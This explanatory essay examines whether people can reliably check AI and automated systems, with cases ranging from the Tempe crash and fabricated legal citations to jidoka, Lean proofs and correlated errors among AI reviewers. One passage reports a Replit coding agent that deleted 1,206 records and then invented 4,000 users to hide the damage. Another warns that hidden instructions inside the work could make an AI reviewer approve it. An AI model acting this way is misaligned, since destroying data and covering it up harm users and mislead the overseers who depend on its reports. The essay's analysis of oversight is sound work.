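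Agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, but this figure is a poor measure of how much more checking people would need to do. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that it counts the time after an employee goes home for the night as a delay.

Anthropic found no sign that the quality of its code was falling, although the number of code changes per engineer grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. As with revert rates, this finding depends on whether anyone would have noticed a decline. Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026) adds that employees chose whether to adopt agents and that Anthropic sells the technology it was studying, so other firms may have very different results.

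### What this means for the fourth premise

For some kinds of work, the experiments support the first half of the fourth premise, that someone who no longer does the work catches too few of its mistakes. People missed almost half of the wrong answers from a browsing agent, more than half of the silent defects in short programs, and most of the dangerous commands. Whether they caught too few depends on how much harm the missed mistakes do. It may be acceptable to miss 46% of the errors in aquarium prices, but it is unacceptable to approve 86% of dangerous commands.

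The evidence that checking takes up much of the saved time is much weaker. None of the experiments that counted missed mistakes measured how long the same people would have needed to do the work themselves. METR compared working times but did not count the mistakes that remained, and Anthropic's figures on supervision do not separate checking from giving instructions. People may therefore save a lot of time even when they check carefully, or they may save it mainly by checking badly.

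The studies also don't show whether people miss mistakes because they handed over the work. None of them had a comparison group that did the same tasks by hand, and such a group would also have made and overlooked mistakes. A better test would randomly assign people to write a program themselves or delegate it, then record the hours they spent and the mistakes that remained. It would also need to run for months, on work that participants cared about, since tasks lasting a few minutes can't show how a reviewer's skill or attention changes over a career.

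## Who is held responsible for a mistake that was missed

The participants who overlooked a wrong aquarium price or an ignored refund faced no consequences. At work, a missed mistake can cost a client money or injure someone, and a court, an employer or the public often blames the checker, who was the last person able to stop it. How fair that is depends on what the checker could realistically have done.

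### Responsibility without authority

Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) examines an imaginary expert computer whose advice is usually correct. The user collects the data, the computer proposes a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the computer, but Woods doubted that users would have this authority in practice. If the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too serious for them, they may accept whatever it proposes. Alternatively, they may protect themselves by always rejecting its advice and finding reasons to call it unreliable. Woods called this the *responsibility-authority double bind*.

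Suppose a loan officer suspects that a computer has wrongly refused an applicant. If she overrules it and the applicant doesn't repay, her manager will ask why she ignored the system. If she accepts the refusal and the applicant would have repaid, nobody will find out. She therefore needs to be much surer of her judgment to overrule the computer than to accept its refusal, even though the rules say the decision is hers.

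Woods points out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility. Someone who gives a problem to a computer hands over most of the work but keeps all of the responsibility. Woods quotes a description of engineers in this position, who used a program to lay out circuits. When the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to finish the job without knowing why it had placed everything else where it did, and so had to rethink the whole problem.

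Woods described the double bind only as a danger, and users don't always go to one extreme or the other. Claude Code's users, for example, approve nearly every command but reject many of the agent's plans. Woods's remedy was for the computer to give users evidence to help them decide for themselves. This would return some authority to users but also much of the work, so it is of limited use to someone who wanted to delegate the decision.

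### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the blame protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

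One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's designers had not given them the information they needed, and its managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor over a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks.

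Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. She describes certification rules under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed under those rules.

Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports of pain. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed immediately after a highly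 publicised accident.

A few selected accidents can't show how often this happens. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves out legal liability, though one of her cases later reached a criminal court.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

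| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with Herzberg ahead in the left lane | Still looking down |
| About 2 | Could still stop in time, if someone braked hard | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers that a collision is imminent and holds back its braking | Still looking down |
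| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Makes no emergency stop | Begins to steer left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification of her and discarded her previous positions each time, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally seen people cross that way.

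Uber had designed the software to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to act. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test equipment. These decisions left Vasquez as the only safeguard. Volvo's simulations suggest that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

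An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone (Newsday, 2023). Either way, this was a much plainer failure than a lapse in a vigilance experiment, where participants are at least trying to watch.

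But Uber had made such a failure more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal blame.

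A prosecutor from a neighbouring county reviewed the case against Uber because the local office had worked with the company. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a letter that gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor in her case told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, it was only a matter of time before something like this happened. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

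Elish wrote about Tempe before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and the case only partly fits her idea. Vasquez could have prevented the death, so blaming her was different from blaming a Therac-25 technician. But she alone faced criminal charges, and her guilt does not show that Uber was blameless, since the company had chosen to rely on one person with little supervision.

### Lawyers and invented citations

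*Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York court decided in June 2023, was the first widely publicised case of a lawyer submitting citations invented by an AI system. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten invented cases in *Mata*, all from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the story to deter other lawyers and calls that assumption naive.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps the database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 for early June 2026. By October 10 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to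 the software vendor Vaquill. Some of these cases involve people without a lawyer. Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre, had to filter those out to analyse the lawyers in the US entries, and said its data became outdated almost immediately.

These totals tripled in under ten months, but that doesn't show that penalties fail to deter, because the number of AI-assisted briefs may also have grown. Suppose courts found invented citations in 700 of 100,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and in 2,100 of 500,000 the next. The count would have tripled while the rate fell from 0.7% to 0.42%. Nobody has published the actual number of AI-assisted briefs, so the real rate can't be calculated. The database also leaves out invented citations that no judge or opponent noticed, so it can't be used to estimate lawyers' catch rate, *c*.

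Courts usually penalise the lawyer who signed the document. In one entry in Charlotin, from May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered them to send the ruling to the client and the bar. Such lawyers fit Elish's description poorly because they can refuse to file a brief, look up the original cases, and find out in minutes whether a quotation is real. Their employers may still press them to work too fast, but theirs is among the strongest cases for holding the checker responsible.

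Lawyers who buy a specialised tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer who knew only those figures would have good reason to read every case the system cites.

### Police officers and AI-drafted reports

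Some US police departments let officers use a language model to draft reports from their body camera audio. The main supplier is Axon, which sells a product called Draft One. The officer is supposed to correct the draft before submitting it and may later have to defend the report in court.

Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, sets out the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) objections to the practice. He argues that these systems are wrong just rarely enough to make people complacent, so many officers won't review their drafts properly. He also thinks that suppliers promise a shortcut and then disclaim responsibility for what happens to people who take it. For example, Axon advertises another product as giving officers "instant answers" about department policy, but tells them always to verify those answers with the official source, which would remove most of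 the benefit if they did it every time.

Axon advises that AI should not replace human decisions, and that departments should teach and remind officers that they are responsible for final decisions. It has also offered a safeguard that inserts nonsense into a draft, so that an officer has to read the text to remove it. Stanley replies that Axon's safeguards are of doubtful value and that departments often don't use them. An officer could also delete an absurd sentence without noticing a plausible one that misquotes a suspect.

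Officers have one advantage over most people who check AI output: they were at the scene. They can compare the draft with what they remember and, where the department allows it, with the recording. This helps them catch false statements more than omissions, since a draft based on audio will leave out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned.

Stanley wants police departments to stop using AI-assisted reports. He makes a good case that officers will miss mistakes, but he doesn't compare the finished reports with those officers write themselves, which also contain mistakes. He is more persuasive about who would suffer for a missed mistake. A suspect could go to prison because of a false sentence, and an officer could be humiliated in court, while the supplier has told everyone in advance to check the reports.

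Stanley accepts that a person who fails to check can deserve blame, but denies that blame fixes the problem. His example is the American B-17 bomber in the Second World War. More than 400 crashed on landing because tired pilots confused two similar levers, one for the wing flaps and one for the landing gear. Engineers almost eliminated these crashes by giving the levers different shapes.

### What European law asks of overseers

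The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies divide this responsibility for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. A person assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
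- remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

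These duties fall on organisations, so the Act does not make the individual overseer responsible. It also covers several things that the Barings managers and the Tempe operator lacked. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A provider has to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, and an overseer can be aware of this and still miss half the mistakes. Most coding agents and contract-drafting tools also fall outside the high-risk category.

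The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments effective July 27 had postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, also criticises Article 14 for not specifying the level at which people must oversee a system. Huang describes an investor who was building a product with Replit's coding agent and had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives, then invented 4,000 users to cover the damage. Huang argues that each step an agent takes can look plausible while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody authorised.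 If so, a company could show that a person had approved 47 separate operations without showing that anyone had considered their combined effect.

### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these systems. He argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies can therefore make matters worse by legitimising flawed and controversial algorithms. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable system can keep it by pointing to the official who reviews each decision. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

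Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would review both before the agency could go ahead. To test oversight of a system that screens benefit claims, the agency might give officials a set of claims with known mistakes and publish how many they caught.

Waiting for proof that officials can oversee an algorithm might prolong a worse system if they already make such decisions badly by hand. A fair test would therefore compare the errors that remain with and without the algorithm. Green's argument is also weaker where checking is easy. Any lawyer can confirm their citations, so a rule requiring them to do so doesn't legitimise a check that people can't perform.

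### The case for keeping someone answerable

There are still reasons to hold someone responsible. A person who will suffer if a mistake is missed has a reason to look for it. Someone harmed by an AI system also needs somebody to demand an explanation or compensation from, since the system can't provide either the way a person could. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable for that reason. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts on your behalf, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on AI agents, which make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

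Holding someone responsible may also deter an organisation from using a system carelessly, but only if the penalty reaches whoever decided to use it. Vasquez's sentence might persuade other test drivers to put their phones away, but it gives a company little reason to hire a second operator. In the Delaware case, the firm's partners learned that a colleague could lose $2,500 while the firm lost nothing. Victims also usually do better claiming against a company, since few test drivers could afford to compensate a family for a death.

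Delegation redistributes responsibility rather than removing it, as Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*. A sensible division would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The checker would answer for not making a check they could have made, and the organisation for the time, tools and staff it provided. The developer would answer for defects that neither of them could reasonably have discovered. Some carmakers already accept liability for crashes that happen while their system is driving.

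### Does accountability help people find mistakes?

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether responsibility makes people more careful. Participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Those who expected to have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions.

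In *Automation bias* (1998), however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots of highly automated aircraft that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said that they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Telling the pilots that they were accountable may have added little because professionals already feel responsible. If lawyers and police officers are like the pilots, another warning that they are responsible will have little effect.

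In a broader review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock conclude that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. It helps when people know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone who is well informed and interested in accuracy, and whose views they can't guess. A fine that arrives months after the brief meets few of these conditions. A senior colleague who regularly picks a contract and asks how the reviewer checked it could meet all of them. People who are called to account after they have committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

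### Adding a signature after a failure

After a failure, organisations often require another person to approve the work. This gives them one more person to hold responsible, but it catches more mistakes only if that person does something that would reveal them. Someone who signs 200 letters a day after a colleague has approved them may have neither the time nor the information to find mistakes.

An experiment on automated flight aids suggests that simply adding people may not help much. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of unreported problems they missed. This is a problem for Article 14's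 reliance on awareness, because awareness seems to help less when the machine fails to report something. However, pairs in Cymek's visual search experiments found more than individuals, so a second person can help when both search.

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and phased out the one-second delay in its own system. The NTSB thought that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight. All of these changes did more than make another person responsible on paper, but Uber made them together, so it would be hard to tell how much any one of them helped.

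A signature can help if it commits the signer to a particular check. The UNC Law Library notes a recent change to one US state's court rules, under which filings must verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who signs that statement knows what to look up and can do so quickly. The rule should therefore catch more invented cases than a general promise to have reviewed the brief, though it won't catch a relevant precedent that the brief omits. Someone could test this by checking a random sample of citations from filings made before and after the change. Counting the lawyers whom judges penalise would be less informative, because that number also depends on how hard judges and opponents look for errors.

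## Handing over the checking together with the work

With a second signature or a second test driver, people still have to watch for a machine's mistakes. The alternative is to build machines that detect their own mistakes, so nobody has to watch. Textile mills did this for one kind of mistake more than a century ago.

### A loom that stops when a thread breaks

A loom weaves cloth from warp threads, which run the length of the fabric, and a weft thread, which a shuttle carries back and forth across them. If a thread breaks and the loom keeps running, the cloth will have a fault. AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)* notes that many workers used to do little but watch for broken warp threads, and this put them in the vigilance trap.

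In 1897 the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda completed a power loom that stopped by itself when the weft broke or ran out. A model that his firm released in 1905 also stopped when a warp thread broke. According to the 1905 model's manual, as reported in Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, nobody had to watch the loom constantly, so one operator could run several. On a later model, the Type G, the tension in each warp thread holds up a small piece of sheet metal. When the thread breaks, the metal drops and the loom stops.

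Suppose a thread breaks on each loom once every two hours on average and takes three minutes to mend. A worker who has to spot the breaks herself can run only as many looms as she can watch. If each loom stops by itself when a thread breaks, it needs her only 2.5% of the time, and in theory she could run 40. These numbers are invented, but the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *The world-beating automatic loom* describes one worker running 30 to 50 Type G looms, a model Toyoda completed in 1924.

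Automatic detection was only part of the reason one worker could run so many looms. Baudin (2015), in *Jidoka isn't just about stop and fix*, points out that the Type G also changed its own shuttles. If the worker in the example had also had to change each loom's shuttle every five minutes, at 15 seconds per change, each loom would have needed her 7.5% of the time, and she could have run only 13. Automatic detection saves less time on a machine that often needs a worker for its ordinary operation.

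Toyota, the carmaker that grew out of the loom business, turned the idea into a general principle called *jidoka*. According to an interview in Meyer's *TPS and Jidoka*, the word's first meaning is separating people from machines. When something abnormal happens, the machine or the worker stops, someone fixes the immediate problem, and then someone looks for its cause. On a modern production line, according to Toyota, a worker who finds a problem presses a button that lights up a board to alert the team's leader, and work does not resume until they have solved it.

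The loom shows that a machine can take over a check with very little understanding. Each metal strip detects one fault that someone defined in advance, a broken thread. It can't detect thread of the wrong colour, so someone still has to inspect the cloth for other faults. If a strip jams, the loom will keep weaving after the thread breaks, with nobody watching, so the mill also has to test the strips.

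### Who must notice that something is wrong?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that could drive itself anywhere). The middle levels differ mainly in who has to notice a problem.

| Level | Who must notice that something is wrong? | What must a person be ready to do? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | Watch the road throughout and take over without warning |
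| 3 | The car, which must then alert the driver | Take over within a set time of the alert |
| 4 | The car, which must also bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing, in the area the car is designed for |

According to AGI Friday's *Levels of Autonomy*, a person must be ready to take control of the car at both Level 2 and Level 3, but at Level 2 the person also has to decide when. A Level 2 driver therefore has to check the car's driving, while a Level 3 driver is a substitute who may read a book until the car signals them to take over.

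The distinction can decide who gets the blame. In October 2025 a Chinese car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway and killed a family of three. The car had failed to detect the lorry, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

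Like the loom, a Level 3 car doesn't rely on a person to watch it, but its job is harder. A loom can stop as soon as a thread breaks and wait indefinitely for someone to fix it. A car at motorway speed has to recognise trouble several seconds before it can no longer cope, because the driver needs that time to put down a book and work out what is happening.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a scale of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a developer could make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. The roles describe how much the user takes part, but they don't determine who finds the mistakes. A user who only observes an agent may have left the checking to a reliable automatic test, or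 may have left the work unchecked.

### Why Google stopped relying on a watching driver

In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. Waymo, the company that the project became, describes the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove to the motorway themselves, merged, and then switched on the software. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew a camera was recording them.

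They liked the cars and found their commutes less tiring, but they did not keep watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google considered features to keep drivers engaged and looked at research on how long people take to resume control. In one study drivers needed five to eight seconds, and in another some took up to 17. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 230 metres in eight seconds and nearly 500 in 17. Even after taking control, a driver who has just looked up may not understand the situation well enough to make the right decision.

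Google decided to build cars that need no human intervention, partly because of drivers' inattention and partly to serve people who can't drive. Waymo doesn't report how many volunteers misbehaved or how often, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells rides in driverless cars. But the volunteers had made an explicit promise and knew they were on camera, so they had more reason to stay alert than most people who supervise a machine.

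The takeover times are also a problem for Level 3. A Level 3 driver no longer has to spot the danger, but still has to get back into the task within seconds. Only Level 4 removes the handover, by making the car responsible for stopping safely.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Europe's carmakers are mostly retreating from Level 3. Mercedes no longer offers it in the revised S-Class, and BMW dropped it from the updated 7 Series, as the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) reported in November. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its programme in 2025.

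These systems worked, but only in narrow conditions. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States, the Mercedes system ran on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year to activate. Its replacement, a Level 2 system, will let German drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. It is useful on far more journeys, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and offer Level 4, though its chief technology officer doesn't expect that in a production car until after 2030.

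Liability is part of the explanation. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) says that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. It also cites expensive sensors, slow regulators and weak demand, which is the reason carmakers mostly give. These reasons are probably connected. A company that pays for crashes has good reason to restrict its system to slow traffic and good weather, and few customers will pay €6,000 or more for a system that restricted.

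The law is moving towards makers' liability all the same, at different speeds:

- In Czechia, the manufacturer has been responsible since January 2026 for traffic offences committed while a system at Level 3 or above is driving, according to Auto.cz's *Imunita vůči pokutám končí* (2026).
- In California, police have been able since July 2026 to send notices of traffic violations by driverless cars to the manufacturer.
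- China's cabinet submitted a draft traffic law in August 2026 that would make the carmaker answerable while a Level 3 system is active, according to Huang's *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (2026).
- The United States has no federal law on the question. National Law Review's *Self-Driving Vehicles* warns that if a Level 3 car asks for help too late, or the driver fails to respond, both the maker and the driver may be liable.

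Chinese rules already make the carmaker mainly responsible while the driving system is active, and the driver is liable only for failing to respond to a request to take over. City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* raises the question of how a driver could prove that the system failed if the carmaker stores and analyses the car's records. As at Barings, the party with something to hide could control the evidence. A log that neither the carmaker nor the driver can alter would make the transfer of responsibility more credible.

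### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers a much more complete handover. A proof written for human readers leaves out steps that seem obvious, and some of those steps turn out to be wrong. In a formal language such as Lean, the author instead writes the theorem and every step of its proof so precisely that a computer can check them. The work has three parts:

1. Someone writes the statement to be proved.
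2. A person or an AI system writes a proof of it.
3. A small program, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the rules, or rejects the proof.

The author of a proof can be completely unreliable if a proof assistant's kernel checks the proof. If an AI system produces 1,000 attempts and 999 are wrong, the kernel rejects the 999 and the user keeps the one that works. The error rate affects how long the search takes but has almost no effect on whether the kernel accepts a wrong proof. Users still have to trust the kernel, but it is far smaller than an AI model, many people have examined it, and programmers have written separate checkers that can repeat its checks.

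The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. For example, mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, but nobody has proved it in more than a century of trying. Suppose someone writes the formal statement as "for every number *n* there are primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, that differ by at most two", but forgets to say that *p* and *q* must be different. An AI system can then choose the same prime for both, and the statement follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel will correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two.

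Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. That is usually far less reading than the whole proof, but a subtle mistake in a definition can still be hard to see.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model. Many had formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript by hand, all 722 would take nearly 14 years. If every manuscript had a formal proof and the specialist needed only an hour to examine the statement it proves, the job would take about 18 working weeks. These times are guesses and will vary enormously between manuscripts, but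 the ratio explains why mathematicians would want the remaining results in Lean too.

A convincing style doesn't show that a proof is correct. AGI Friday cites tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates AI systems on mathematics. In those tests, leading models produced bogus proofs when asked to prove false theorems, though less and less often. Anyone reading a manuscript without a formal proof has to allow for bogus reasoning at every step.

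### When one AI system reviews another

Most work has no formal statement to check it against. Nobody can write down everything that makes a supply contract good, so a firm that wants to delegate the checking may have a second AI system review the first one's draft. Anthropic's automated check on the commands in Claude Code works the same way. An AI reviewer can read the thousandth contract as closely as the first. But it may have learned the same falsehood as the system that wrote the draft, in which case it will approve the mistake every time.

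Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 contracts, 100 of which contain a serious mistake, and a reviewing system catches 80 of them. The firm then adds two more reviewers that are just as good. If the reviewers miss mistakes independently, each added reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes left by those before it. Suppose instead that 15 of the 100 mistakes come from a misunderstanding of the law that all the systems share, so no reviewer can catch them. Each reviewer catches about 94% of the other 85. One reviewer still finds 80 mistakes, so testing a single reviewer would not reveal the difference.

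| Number of reviewers | Mistakes left if reviewers miss independently | Mistakes left if 15 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 15.0 |

In general, if a share *s* of the mistakes is invisible to every reviewer, and each of *n* reviewers independently catches a share *d* of the rest,

residual error = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)ⁿ]

As the firm adds reviewers, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the residual error in the example can never fall below 1.5%.

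Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 AI models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that they share many mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

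Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that different models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, a bias that makes them less reliable as reviewers.

These results matter to a firm that asks two models the same question and has a person look only when the answers differ. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about ten questions, and if they chose their wrong answers at random, they would give the same one on about three of those. If they were both wrong on 50 questions and gave the same answer on 60% of them, 30 wrong answers would reach the client without a person checking them.

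Both papers tested models that are now old, mostly on questions with a fixed set of answers. Some wrong answers tempt people too, so models may agree on them without having learned the same false belief. Neither paper measured how many of an AI agent's mistakes in a real contract would get past another AI system. The papers are good evidence against assuming that models make mistakes independently, but a firm can't use them to work out what share of mistakes all of its reviewers will miss.

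Using a reviewer model from another company probably helps a little, but giving the reviewer a different source of evidence should help more. A reviewer that compares the sum in a debt claim with the original invoice can catch a wrong figure even if it is the same model that drafted the claim. Like a second human inspector, the reviewer should also avoid reading the performer's explanation before it reaches a verdict. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the work itself may contain hidden instructions that make an AI reviewer approve it, a risk that human reviewers don't face in quite this form.

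A firm should test its AI reviewer on mistakes that the AI doing the work has made. Suppose the firm's lawyers plant 50 errors in contracts and the reviewer finds 45. The lawyers chose errors that a lawyer would think of, and the reviewer may do far worse on the kinds of error that a language model makes.

### What a real transfer requires

Similarities among the loom, the Lean proof and the Level 4 car suggest when a person can stop checking. The task needs a bounded domain, so that everyone knows which mistakes the machine has to catch and where it is no longer allowed to act. Someone has to measure the residual error in that domain. The check must be independent of whatever does the work. The machine must be able to stop without causing harm when the check fails or it reaches the edge of its domain. Finally, someone other than the person who stopped checking must bear the loss from any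 remaining mistake, because otherwise that person would still have good reason to check.

| Condition | Self-stopping loom | Lean proof | Level 3 car | AI system reviewing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Broken threads | One formal statement | Approved roads, speeds and weather | Seldom |
| Measured residual error | The mill can count faults in the cloth | Very low for the proof, unknown for the statement | The maker can measure it in trials | Only if the firm tests for it |
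| Independent check | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the car judges its own limits | Partly, since models share mistakes |
| Safe stop | Yes | Yes | Only if the driver responds or the car can stop itself | Yes, if the contract waits for approval |
| Someone else bears the loss | The mill, not the weaver | Not usually | The maker, in some countries | Seldom |

A task can meet only some of these conditions. Garfield Law's software has a fairly bounded domain, since it pursues small debts and may not propose case law, and its named solicitors answer for its mistakes. A client could reasonably stop reading the letters if the firm also measured how many contained a serious mistake, compared every sum and date with the original invoice, and held back any claim with an unusual feature, such as a debtor who disputes the quality of the work. The client would still need compensation for any claim lost through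 the software's mistake. If the solicitors were liable only to a regulator, the client would bear that loss even after handing over the checking.

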